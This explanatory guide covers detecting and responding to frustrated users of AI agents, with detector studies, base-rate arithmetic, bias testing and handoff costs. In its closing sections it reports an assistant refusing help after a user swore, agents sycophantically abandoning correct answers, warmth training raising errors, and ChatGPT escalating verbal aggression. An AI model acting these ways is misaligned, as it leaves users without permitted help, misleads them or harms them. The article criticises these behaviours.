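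An undone edit can be strong evidence that the user rejected the work, even if the user doesn't mention it. A program with access to the files or their version history could detect one by comparing the agent's version with the version at the time of the user's next message. If the agent's lines have disappeared, the user may have rejected them, but may also be trying two approaches in turn. Partial edits are even harder to interpret, because correcting one line of fifty could be a sign of dissatisfaction or a finishing touch.

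Abandonment is the least clear of these traces, because satisfied users close the window too. The events just before the user leaves can help tell the two cases apart. A session that ends after a passing test is less worrying than one that ends after three failed tests.

### Combining signals

*TRACE*, a system developed at Amazon, shows how to turn several signals into one decision. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, look for conversations in which a user's dissatisfaction points to an error in the agent's instructions, documents or tool descriptions. A language model reads the record of a session and reports any of eight signals. For each it quotes the evidence and states its confidence from 0 to 1. Ordinary code then multiplies each confidence by a fixed weight and keeps the largest result:

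score = maximum of (weight × confidence)

A session moves to the next stage, which searches for the cause, if it scores at least 0.7 or if a tool failed to run.

| Signal | Weight | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrects the agent | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| A tool fails to run | 1.0 | Any |
| The user redirects a misunderstanding, asks for clarification or repeats a request | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| The user expresses negative sentiment, the conversation drifts or the user gives up | 0.5 | Cannot pass alone |

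If the model is 0.9 confident that a user repeated a request, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the session passes. If it is 0.85 confident, the score is 0.68 and the session doesn't pass. Small differences in the model's confidence in its own judgement can therefore decide the outcome.

Because the rule takes the maximum score instead of adding scores, signals with a weight of 0.5 can never score above 0.5, even together. A user who writes "That's frustrating" and then "Forget it" scores at most 0.5, while one who asks what a term means can score 0.72. These weights make sense for finding errors in an agent's documents, since a correction indicates what is wrong and an expression of anger may not. A detector for identifying frustrated users would need different weights.

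A detector could also combine the signals by multiplying together the chances that each one is a false alarm and subtracting the result from 1. If two signals score 0.5 each, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is enough to pass. But the formula treats the signals as independent, and a language model may report the same angry sentence as both negative sentiment and giving up. Taking the highest score instead avoids counting that sentence twice.

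The weights need testing. Zhao and colleagues give abandonment a weight of 1.0 in one place, where they list it among the explicit signals, and 0.5 in another. Abandonment alone is enough to trigger an investigation at 1.0 but not at 0.5. Their published evaluation used 75 synthetic sessions, 60 with dissatisfaction and 15 without, so it can't show which weights work best with real users.

### A cheap filter before an expensive judge

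Running an LLM judge on every conversation may cost too much. A common solution is to run a cheap detector on everything and send only the conversations it flags to the judge. The judge can then discard false alarms such as "wtf! It is working!", but it never sees the frustrated users whom the filter missed. The share of frustrated conversations that the whole system finds is therefore:

overall recall = filter's recall × judge's recall on the cases that pass

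Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 conversations involve a frustrated user. For the judge, the table below uses error rates from tests by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, in which GPT-4o, given no examples, found 96% of the frustrated conversations and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Their word list found 1% of the frustrated conversations and wrongly flagged none of the others. The loose filter is hypothetical and finds 90% of the frustrated conversations but wrongly flags 40% of the others. The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same whichever conversations it is given.

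| Design | Conversations judged | Frustrated conversations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 10,000 | 1,920 | 1,360 |
| Loose filter, then judge | 5,000 | 1,728 | 544 |
| Word list, then judge | 20 | 19 | 0 |

If the word list filters conversations first, the judge finds only 19 of the 1,920 frustrated conversations it could have found without the list. A perfect judge would find only 20. The loose filter halves the judge's work and loses only 192 of the conversations the judge would have found, although it would be a poor detector on its own because most of what it flags is a false alarm.

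Developers should therefore set the first stage to miss as few frustrated users as possible and use the judge to filter out false positives. They can flag a conversation if any one of several easily computed signals appears, such as a listed word, a repeated request, a sudden drop in message length or an interruption. The clinic patient's conversation would then reach the judge because of the repetition, even though the patient used no negative words. Developers can also train a small model to recognise individual items from a learned rubric, as Lin and colleagues did so that SPUR could run without calling a large language model.

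To find what the filter misses, a company should also send the judge a random sample of the unflagged conversations. In the example with the loose filter, 200 of the 5,000 unflagged conversations involve a frustrated user, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 20 of them. If the sample contained 60, the filter would be missing around 600 frustrated conversations, and the company would need to loosen it or add another signal.

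## Measuring how accurate detection is

Two studies of real conversations got very different results for how well a language model can detect an unhappy user. In booking and reception conversations labelled by experts, GPT-4o found 96% of the frustrated users. In ChatGPT conversations labelled by the users themselves, the newer GPT-5.1 did only a little better than guessing. The studies differ in who labelled the conversations, how much the model could read and what the users wanted, and each difference probably contributes to the gap.

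### Booking conversations labelled by experts

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared detectors on 555 conversations. Their experts had labelled about a third of these frustrated. The models are old, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing kinds of detector. The table gives precision and recall for frustrated conversations. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for frustrated conversations and the F1 score for the rest.

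| Detector | What it read | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | User's messages | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment model | Whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment model | Last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Repetition and length features | Whole conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
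| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The word list's perfect precision means very little because it is based on only one or two flags. Users were frustrated in roughly 183 of the conversations, and the list's recall was 0.01. Its macro-F1 of 0.41 is almost the same as the 0.40 that a detector would get on this data by never flagging anyone. The sentiment model flags too many conversations when it reads them whole, and its precision of 0.34 is about what random flagging would achieve.

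GPT-4o without examples correctly flagged about 176 of the 183 frustrated conversations and wrongly flagged about 63 of the other 372. When it could read only the user's last message, its macro-F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67, while the much smaller sentiment model scored 0.65. Giving GPT-4o two examples raised its last-message score to 0.75. Most of its advantage therefore came from reading the conversation, which makes sense when users type or say about three words at a time.

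These scores measure agreement with the experts. The experts followed guidelines, and GPT-4o followed a prompt that listed signs of frustration. If the guidelines and the prompt listed similar signs, some of the agreement comes from that shared definition, and the scores would be lower with annotators who thought of frustration differently.

### ChatGPT messages labelled by users

Saito and colleagues tested detectors on their 824 English messages by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which describes how well a detector ranks cases without setting a single threshold. To calculate it, one sorts the messages from the highest score to the lowest, notes the precision at each message from a truly dissatisfied user, and averages these values.

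Suppose two of ten users are dissatisfied. If the detector ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first dissatisfied user and 2/4 at the second, and the area is the average of the two, 75%. If it ranks them fourth and ninth, the area is (1/4 + 2/9) / 2, or 24%. Over many cases, random ranking gives an area close to the base rate, which is 17.8% in this study.

| Area under the curve, % | ChatGPT's reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | User's previous and current messages |
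|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| BERT-small, trained on the data | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Local Outlier Factor, OpenAI embeddings | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

GPT-5.1 did best with the user's message alone, and two examples made almost no difference (26.1%). Its prompt asked for a 1 or a 0, so it sorted the messages into only two groups. If those labels were its only scores, an area of 26% would fit a detector with, for instance, a recall of 60% and a precision of 31%:

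0.60 × 0.31 + 0.40 × 0.178 = 0.26

The first term covers the dissatisfied users the model flags, and the second covers the other 40%, whom it leaves in random order. A model that gave graded scores might rank the messages somewhat better.

The small trained model scored 33.1% with the user's message and 32.0% without it, which shows little ability to read the user's reaction. It may have learned which kinds of ChatGPT reply tend to dissatisfy people, such as one that opens with an apology for the confusion. That is useful for predicting dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues also split the data by message, so messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. They acknowledge that splitting by conversation would be stricter.

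The test omits dissatisfied users who left without sending another message. Saito and colleagues removed 50 of 157 English conversations for this reason.

### Why the two results differ

The choice of measure explains a small part of the gap. By the same formula, GPT-4o's recall of 0.96 and precision of 0.74 on the booking data correspond to an area of about 72%. If the base rate had been 17.8% instead of a third, its precision would have been about 55% and the area about 54%. That is still twice GPT-5.1's result, so the difference in base rates doesn't explain the whole gap either.

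Sample size doesn't explain it either. Each of Saito and colleagues' test sets had only about 250 messages, about 44 of them dissatisfied, and GPT-5.1's score varied by about 2.5 percentage points between sets. That much variation could obscure small differences between detectors, but it is far too little to account for a score of 54%.

The unit of text matters much more. GPT-4o read the whole conversation, while GPT-5.1 saw one user message and at most one message before it. GPT-4o's drop to 0.67 on the last message shows how much worse a detector can do with less text. But adding ChatGPT's reply made GPT-5.1 worse, perhaps because it misclassified changes of subject as complaints.

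Accuracy also depends on the domain. Someone booking an appointment has one goal, and a reader can see whether the agent is meeting it. ChatGPT users may want anything, so a message such as "5 more" is much harder to interpret.

The remaining factor is the labels. A good enough reader can in principle identify what the experts saw in a conversation, but not dissatisfaction that users marked but never showed in the conversation. Dissatisfaction is also often milder than frustration, so it is probably harder to detect.

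The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* gives some evidence that users' labels are hard to match even when people have definite tasks. It uses 6,474 replies that 90 Chinese users rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, recipes, gifts or courses of study. Language models with general instructions reached an F1 of only 0.17 to 0.30 on the replies rated 3 or lower. Giving a model a summary of the same user's ratings on other tasks raised the F1 to 0.37 and the correlation with users' scores to 0.36, compared with a correlation of 0.19 for a judge with plain instructions. People evidently have different standards, and a model given information about a person's standards can judge a little better for that person. But these models were given only the reply and what came before it, so they had to predict dissatisfaction without the user's next message.

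Neither of the two main studies varied only the labeller, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from who labelled the conversations. Measuring that would require expert and user labels for the same conversations. Until someone collects both, GPT-4o's 96% is best read as its success at finding users whom a careful reader would call frustrated.

### Chat logs and coding sessions

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested GPT-4o-mini on a related task, finding user messages that contain feedback, whether praise or complaint. When the model had to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, its precision was 61.1% and its recall 35.9%. The researchers' labels agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.70), so unclear labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the low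 recall. In later turns, more than half of user messages contained feedback, so a precision of 61.1% may be little better than flagging those messages at random.

On an easier set of short excerpts, the same model and prompt had a precision of 100% and a recall of 69.2%. Every excerpt ended with a message that contained feedback, so the perfect precision is uninformative. The difference in recall shows that a detector will score much better on clear, preselected examples than on whole conversations.

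Newer models do better on labels that people can apply consistently. Tang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's labels for breakdowns in coding sessions with experts' labels. The model was least accurate on the cause of the breakdown (72%) and the severity of the damage (64%). Two human annotators agreed on only 65% of cases for cause and 71% for severity, so much of the difficulty comes from questions that people also answer inconsistently.

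Tests on artificial data can also overstate a model's accuracy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide whether a revised answer addressed a user's complaint. The judge's agreement with human annotators was high on model-written complaints about deliberately planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but low on complaints from real users (0.24). Tests of frustration detectors on invented customer messages will probably have a similar problem, although the task is different.

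### How the base rate changes precision

With b as the base rate, the formula for precision is:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

On the booking data, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.83 without examples, and a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.97 with two examples. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 conversations if these rates held everywhere.

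| Base rate | Frustrated users flagged, no examples | False alarms, no examples | Precision, no examples | Precision, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3,168 | 1,139 | 74% | 92% |
| 5% | 480 | 1,615 | 23% | 54% |
| 1% | 96 | 1,683 | 5% | 18% |

The detector found nearly every frustrated user, but it also wrongly flagged 17% of the other conversations. If 1% of conversations involve a frustrated user, about 18 of every 19 alarms are false. For half of its alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of the other conversations.

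The base rate can also change which detector is better. On the original data, the version without examples has the higher F1 for frustrated conversations, 0.83 against 0.77. At a base rate of 5%, its F1 drops to 0.37, while the version with two examples gets 0.59. A company that chose its detector from the published ranking could easily choose the wrong one for its own users. (It might still prefer the version without examples if missing a frustrated user costs it much more than a false alarm does.)

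Recall and specificity also vary between services. A service with many long negotiations will produce more false alarms than one where people ask a single question. The calculation gives only a first estimate, so a company still has to measure both rates on its own conversations.

### Phone calls

Negative emotion can be very rare in real customer service. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani (2026), in *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls*, found clear negative emotion in fewer than 1% of randomly sampled conversations with automated phone agents. To get enough examples, they searched for calls in which the system had probably misunderstood the caller, and added some random ones. Experts who could hear the whole call then labelled 566 of 1,596 caller turns as negative. A second test set of 206 turns combined turns already labelled for swearing or anger with turns from neutral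 or satisfied callers.

| Model | Input | Recall, realistic calls | Recall, calls chosen for overt anger | Specificity, realistic calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Transcript | 35% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transcript | 39% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Audio | 40% | 91% | 90% |
| Aero, trained for the task | Audio | 49% | 87% | 86% |
| Kimi Audio | Audio | 54% | 73% | 87% |

All five models found far more of the negative turns in the set chosen for overt anger. Choosing test examples by their angry words favours any detector that recognises such words. The realistic set included callers who said only "yes" or "no" irritably. The models received just that one turn, as audio or text, while the experts knew what had led up to it. When the researchers also gave Gemini the three preceding exchanges as text, its recall on the realistic set rose from 38% to 60%, but its precision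 fell from 75% to 61%.

Precision is inflated even on the realistic set, because 35% of its turns were negative. Aero, the model the researchers recommend for live use, had 67% precision on this set. If only 1% of turns were negative, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 3%. The true figure may be higher, because many of the set's non-negative turns came from calls that had gone wrong and were probably harder to classify than turns from ordinary calls.

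The audio models mostly found more of the realistic negative turns than the text models did, so the voice seems to help in real calls. It may not help much when the frustration is mild. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, none of the eight models recognised a mildly frustrated voice in more than 3.1% of clips when the words were neutral. Ten human listeners, judging short excerpts of calm and frustrated speech, were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the eight models detected strong anger performed by actors in 73% to 100% of clips, so a good score on acted anger does not show that a model will detect mild frustration in a caller.

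The same experiment shows that these models rely heavily on words. Rewriting the request in frustrated language made them 41 to 75 percentage points more likely to report a frustrated voice, even though they were told to judge only the tone and ignore the content.

### Whose frustration detectors misjudge

An overall score can hide large differences between users. There are few direct measurements for frustration, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks. This evidence is more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for estimating how large they are.

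Sarcasm can mislead a detector because it expresses frustration in positive words. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested four language models on sarcasm in text that mixes Hindi and English, a common way of writing in India. Without examples, the best model reached 60.4% accuracy and the worst 49.5%, on a set where guessing would give about 50%. All four did significantly better on English. A detector could therefore recognize the sarcasm in "Great, now both files are gone" but miss it in the same remark from a user who switches between languages.

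People who swear out of habit cause false alarms. If a developer swears in one message out of ten, whatever their mood, a detector that looks for swear words would flag 65% of their ten-message sessions. Language models can do better by using context, but how much better needs to be measured. One way is to compare their false alarm rates on messages with and without swearing, all taken from sessions that went well.

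Detectors can misclassify ordinary speech as hostile because of its dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers of the time were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias began with the annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its dialect. Those classifiers are out of date, but newer language models still have trouble with non-standard English. *Far Out* (2026), which tests models on Australian and Indian slang, cites findings that models perform worse on Indian, Nigerian and African American English than on standard American and British English. Its error analysis includes "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie. A detector that doesn't recognize the expression could easily classify it as an insult.

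Detectors that look for changes in style may misclassify messages from second-language writers. One user in Saito and colleagues' data wrote "How do i uninstall wgcebas from my pc" and then "Isnt there other way to delete it". The change in style, including the dropped words, helped the detector to recognise dissatisfaction. Someone still learning English might drop the same words in any mood. A learner may also complain in polite textbook phrases because those are the ones they know, and a detector could then miss the frustration.

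Saito and colleagues also ran tests on just 26 Japanese, 20 Polish and 6 Spanish conversations. Comparing a message with the user's previous one, which had helped most in English, gave little or no benefit in Polish and Japanese and mixed results in Spanish. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may express dissatisfaction less openly, citing research in which Japanese speakers disclosed less about themselves than English speakers did. Their data can't confirm this, because dissatisfaction was no harder to detect from the user's message alone in Japanese than in English. On that test, the Local Outlier Factor detector scored about 4 to 6 points above chance in Japanese and 2 to 3 points above it in English. With so few conversations, the safer conclusion is that a detector tuned on English needs a new test in every other language.

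Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' language models had trouble with very short exchanges. Such exchanges can also lead to uneven errors, because the detector will be less reliable for customers who habitually write less, and the overall score won't show this difference.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

A company can't take its accuracy figures from any of these studies because its users, base rate and agent will differ. It can run its own test in seven steps.

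1. Decide what the detector is for and give it only what it will have at that moment. Labelling rules can break this condition without anyone noticing. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which classifies developers' satisfaction with an AI assistant, counts an apology in the assistant's next reply as evidence that the user was dissatisfied. This is reasonable for labelling old logs. A live detector has to decide before that reply exists, so it should not see the reply in the test.

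2. Draw a random sample of real conversations to estimate the base rate, then add a second sample that is rich in likely frustration. Use several signals to find the second sample, such as repeated requests, early exits and low ratings, because a search for angry words will mostly find angry words. Keep the two samples separate, and calculate precision for the base rate in the random one.

3. Have at least two people label each case independently, and keep both labels. *Reading Between the Lines* has a "cannot judge" category for messages that don't contain enough evidence, which is better than forcing a guess. Tell annotators about dialects they may not know. Ask a random sample of users whether something was blocking them and how they felt, since only their answers can show how often the annotators are wrong.

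4. Set aside a final test set that nobody uses for choosing prompts or thresholds, and keep all of a user's conversations on one side of the split. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani chose their instructions for Gemini using the same realistic set on which they report its accuracy as an annotator, so those figures may be somewhat optimistic. Baumann and colleagues tried 9 to 11 models with two to four wordings of each prompt against 100 human labels. With that many combinations, the winner on a small set may owe its place partly to luck.

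5. Compare the detector with simple alternatives: never flagging anyone, a word list, a count of repeated requests, and the same model reading only the last message. If the full system barely beats the repetition count, the company can save itself the cost of the language model.

6. Report the four counts (correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct non-flags) and a range of uncertainty for each rate. If a detector finds 176 of 183 frustrated users, its recall is probably between 92% and 98%. If it finds 19 of 20, the range is about 76% to 99%, although the headline figure is almost the same.

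7. Measure errors separately for each language, for short and long conversations, and for people who often swear. This takes more data than an overall score. If a detector wrongly flags 17% of 50 non-frustrated users in one group, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. With 500 users, the range narrows to 14% to 21%.

Paired messages are a cheaper way to find differences between groups. The company rewrites a message with swearing, in a dialect or in a learner's English, without changing its meaning, and checks whether the detector's score changes. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* used a similar method to compare neutral and frustrated wording. Of its 400 rewritten requests, 47 failed an automatic check because they had lost information about the task, so someone should read the rewrites before they are used. A speaker of the dialect should check any dialect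 rewrites.

Recall is the hardest figure to measure when frustration is rare. At a base rate of 1%, GPT-4o without examples would flag about 1,779 of 10,000 conversations and leave 8,221 unflagged, including just 4 frustrated ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations would probably find none of the four. But that result would only show that frustrated conversations probably make up less than 0.3% of the unflagged ones, so about 25 could still have been missed and recall could be as low as 79%. The company can narrow this range by reading more unflagged conversations, starting with those that a different kind of detector flags, provided it also keeps a random sample to cover the rest.

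## Responding to a frustrated or hostile user

When a detector correctly flags a user as frustrated, something has probably gone wrong for the user, but the flag doesn't identify the problem. Most of what the agent should do next would also be right for a calm user, such as checking the request again, or admitting a mistake and fixing it. Detection errors matter mainly for steps that have a downside if the user wasn't frustrated, such as transferring the conversation to an employee or ending it.

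### Writing the reply

Suppose that the clinic patient, after offers of 3:30 and 4:15, writes "AFTER 6!! Are you even reading this, you useless thing?" The agent should look for the step that failed by comparing the request with what it did. In this case it searched Thursday's calendar without the time limit, so it should search again with the limit before it writes anything. A good reply would then be:

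> You asked for Thursday after 6 pm and I offered you two afternoon times. That was my mistake. Thursday has no openings after 6, and the next evening appointment is Tuesday at 6:20. Shall I book it, or would you like the receptionist to call you about Thursday?

A bad reply to the same message would be:

> I'm so sorry you're frustrated. I understand how upsetting this must be. I have an opening on Thursday at 4:45. Would that work for you?

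The second reply is far more sympathetic, but it repeats the error, so the patient has to state the time limit a fourth time. The first reply mentions the mistake without commenting on the patient's feelings, which is also safer when the detector is wrong. At a precision of 23%, an agent that told every flagged user "you seem frustrated" would be wrong 77% of the time, whereas "I offered you two afternoon times" is true whatever the patient feels.

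An agent can also fail by objecting to the user's tone. In a forum post titled *AI refuses to answer because of swearing?*, a Brave browser user complained that they had sworn at Brave's assistant after getting wrong answers, and it offered further help only if the conversation stayed "respectful and constructive". This reply leaves the original problem unsolved and creates another. The opposite error is to give in. If the booking agent answered "You're right, you're booked for Thursday at 6:30", the patient would calm down but later arrive to find the clinic closed.

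The agent should apologise only for its own mistakes. If it searched correctly and a clinic has no evening appointments, it should say so without apologising for the search, because an apology would leave the patient thinking that a better search might find a slot.

Sometimes the agent can't tell what failed. The developer who reports that "the dates come out as plain numbers" may have a faulty export, or a correct export and a spreadsheet program that displays dates as numbers. The agent can find out with one question, "Which program do you open the file in?", whereas asking five would push the work of finding the fault back onto the developer. After a repair, the agent should check the dates in the exported file before it reports success, since this developer has already received one fix that changed nothing.

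Sympathy may still help, as it did in the trial Picard reported. But that trial compared it only with ignoring users and with letting them vent, so it doesn't show how sympathy compares with a repair, or what happens when an agent sympathises and then makes the same mistake again. A short apology alongside a real fix has almost no downside, but repeated apologies without a fix probably do more harm than good.

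### Keeping the answer the same when the tone changes

When an angry user objects to a correct answer, the agent may abandon it to please them, which is a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests). The agent can also make the opposite mistake and defend an answer it should recheck.

Suppose that 900 of an agent's 1,000 answers are right, and that users object to 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The agent will get 60 objections to wrong answers and 45 to right ones. An objection therefore lowers the chance that an answer is right from 90% to 43% (45 in 105), so the agent should check the answer again.

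Swearing is further evidence that the agent was wrong only if people who object to wrong answers swear more often than people who object to right ones. Suppose 60 users object to wrong answers and 45 object to right ones. If one in five swears in each group, the agent gets 12 rude objections to wrong answers and 9 to right ones, and the chance that it was right is still 43%.

The check has to bring in new evidence, such as a test run or a look at the source document. If it confirms 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, about 43 right answers and 6 wrong ones pass, so the agent can be 88% confident in an answer that passes. The agent should then keep that answer and give the user the evidence. A second, angrier message with no new information should barely change the agent's confidence, because the user is repeating an objection the agent has already considered.

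Developers can unintentionally make an agent less accurate by training it to sound kinder. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth made more errors, especially with users who expressed sadness. The researchers produced the training material by having existing responses rewritten to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use "we" to build closeness. Errors increased even though the rewriting instructions required every factual detail to be preserved.

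The experiment tested a model trained to be warm in general, so it doesn't show that one sentence of acknowledgement from an ordinary model causes errors. Sadness also differs from frustration. Still, a company that retrains its agent to sound warmer should retest its accuracy, including with upset users. It can use the same paired-message method that reveals bias in a detector, asking the agent the same questions in calm, sad and angry wording and counting the correct answers for each version. A developer can also have the agent settle on its answer before adjusting the wording, which makes any change of substance easier to notice.

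Safety rules need the same protection, because refusals can anger users. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) reports that in a study by the company Searchable, 8% of abusive messages came directly after a chatbot had refused a request or lectured the user about safety. Many of the refused requests were for images of real people or for lyrics in the style of a particular artist. The user's anger doesn't make a correct refusal wrong, but the agent can drop the lecture, say in one sentence what it won't do, and offer a close alternative, such as an original song on the same theme. If the refusal was a mistake, the agent should say so and do the task.

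An agent that relaxes its rules, grants refunds or moves people up a queue because they are angry gives everyone else a reason to act angry. It would also give a patient who calmly types "Thursday after 6 pm please" worse service than one who swears.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

A handoff takes up an employee's time whether or not the user needed one, so it pays only if the flag is likely enough to be right. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is truly frustrated, B the gain from acting on a truly frustrated user, and C the cost of acting on anyone else. The average gain from acting is:

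p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose each handoff costs €6 in receptionist time and solving a frustrated patient's problem is worth €20 to the clinic. Then B is 20 − 6 = 14, C is 6, and the threshold is 6/20, or 0.30. Handing over every flagged conversation gains an average of €8.80 per handoff at a precision of 0.74 and loses an average of €1.40 at 0.23.

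The table applies these values to 10,000 conversations, using GPT-4o's error rates on the booking data with and without examples in its prompt.

| Base rate | Version | Useful handoffs | Needless handoffs | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | No examples | 3,168 | 1,139 | 74% | €37,518 gain |
| 5% | No examples | 480 | 1,615 | 23% | €2,970 loss |
| 5% | Two examples | 330 | 285 | 54% | €2,910 gain |

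With these costs, the version without examples has a net benefit only if more than about 7% of conversations involve a frustrated user. The version with two examples misses more frustrated users, but it has a net benefit above about 2%.

Precision is an average over all flagged conversations, and the clinic doesn't have to treat them all alike. Suppose that 23 of 100 flagged patients are frustrated. In 20 of the conversations the signs are strong, such as a request repeated three times, and 15 of these patients are frustrated. The other 80 conversations include only 8 frustrated patients. The clinic would lose €140 if it handed over all 100 conversations, but gain €180 if it handed over just the 20. To use a detector's score this way, the company has to check it against labelled conversations. About 80% of the conversations that score 0.8, for example, should involve a frustrated user. A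 language model's stated confidence may not pass that check.

B also depends on what the employee can do. If the receptionist can solve only half of the problems, handing off a frustrated patient is worth €10 on average before costs, B falls to 4, and the threshold doubles to 0.60. The version with two examples would then lose money at a base rate of 5%, because its precision would still be 54%. If the receptionist has no evening slots either, B is negative, and even a perfect detector would not make the transfer worthwhile.

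Offering a handoff is much less disruptive than imposing one. A contented patient who reads "or would you like the receptionist to call you?" can ignore it and lose only a few seconds. The patient also knows whether they are frustrated, which the detector can only estimate. An agent can therefore make the offer on weak evidence and reserve automatic transfers for cases where waiting for an answer would be dangerous. If the patient has already asked for a person, the agent doesn't need a detector. In every case, it should pass on the original request, what it tried and what failed, so that the patient doesn't have to start again.

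Surveys suggest that many people want to be handed off to a human. Quantum Metric, a software company, found that 54% of British consumers feel that only a conversation with a human truly resolves their issues, according to TechRadar's *Rude Britannia*. The survey measured what people believe, and a handoff may still disappoint them if the employee has the same calendar and rules as the agent. A company can measure the benefit by offering a handoff to a random half of flagged users and comparing how many problems get solved in each half. It would need just under 400 conversations in each half to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of problems solved. The company could use the same design to compare a plain correction with a correction plus an apology.

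A company that builds its detector on Claude should also read Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which prohibits using its models for systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is in a section on surveillance that exempts analysis people have agreed to and analysis of aggregated or anonymised data, so whether it covers a handoff detector may depend on users' consent. A rule that counts repeated requests or failed bookings is less likely to fall under the ban, because it records events without inferring how the user feels.

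### Does swearing get worse answers?

The press has widely covered Searchable's study as evidence that rudeness backfires. The British company, which sells analysis of how brands appear in chatbots' answers, examined 8 million messages that volunteers had exchanged with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other services between September 2025 and September 2026. One in three American users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot.

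Press accounts give two sets of results that are easy to confuse because 35% and 24% appear in both with opposite meanings. TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* reports how often the chatbot fixed the problem in its next reply. Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) and 24 Канал's *Огромное количество людей оскорбляет ИИ* give figures for the end of the conversation.

| Outcome | Plain complaint | Complaint with swearing or insults |
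|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the next reply | 35% | 24% |
| Fixed by the end of the conversation | 41% | 31% |
| Still not fixed at the end | 24% | 35% |

All six figures could be correct, since the share of fixed problems rises between the next reply and the end in both groups. The repeated numbers could also come from a mix-up in one of the accounts. Either way, the share of fixed problems was about 10 percentage points lower for rude complaints.

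This doesn't show that rudeness caused the difference, as Digi24's *De ce nu este bine să înjuri ChatGPT* notes. People probably swear more when the problem is hard or when several attempts have already failed. Suppose that a chatbot fixes 45% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones in its next reply, whatever the user's tone. If two thirds of plain complaints and 30% of rude ones concern easy problems, the results match Searchable's exactly:

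plain complaints: 0.67 × 45% + 0.33 × 15% = 35%

rude complaints: 0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 15% = 24%

Rude complaints may contain less information. An agent can't tell from "This is garbage" what went wrong, but "the dates are still plain numbers, you idiot" describes the fault as well as a polite report would. A researcher reading the conversation may also count a problem as unsolved if an angry user leaves without confirming the fix.

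Experiments can avoid these difficulties by changing only the tone of a question. In 2025, researchers at Pennsylvania State University gave ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and history, each in five tones. According to Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, the polite versions asked whether the model "would be so kind" as to solve the question, and a very rude one began "Hey, gofer". The model answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, as WDEF's *Study Finds That Using Rude Prompts May Boost ChatGPT Accuracy* reports. The difference is two questions out of fifty, in a preprint that tested one model. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin et al., 2024), an earlier study of models including ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2-70B, concluded the opposite, that impolite prompts often lead to worse performance. In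 one exception from that study, cited in Live Science's *Being mean to ChatGPT increases its accuracy*, the rudest setting scored 76.47% and the most polite 75.82%.

The two experiments disagree, so they don't settle how much of Searchable's gap comes from rudeness itself and how much from harder problems. They also used old models and tested prompts at the start of a conversation rather than complaints after a failure. Researchers could test this directly by taking real conversations up to the complaint, writing a polite and a rude version of the complaint with the same information, and having the same agent answer both.

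An agent that stays polite after one insult may not stay polite through prolonged abuse. Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper found that ChatGPT returned verbal aggression when exposed to conflict and eventually became more aggressive than the person, according to Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the conversations involved GPT-4o, which it no longer offers. The result is a reason to include long hostile conversations in an agent's tests.

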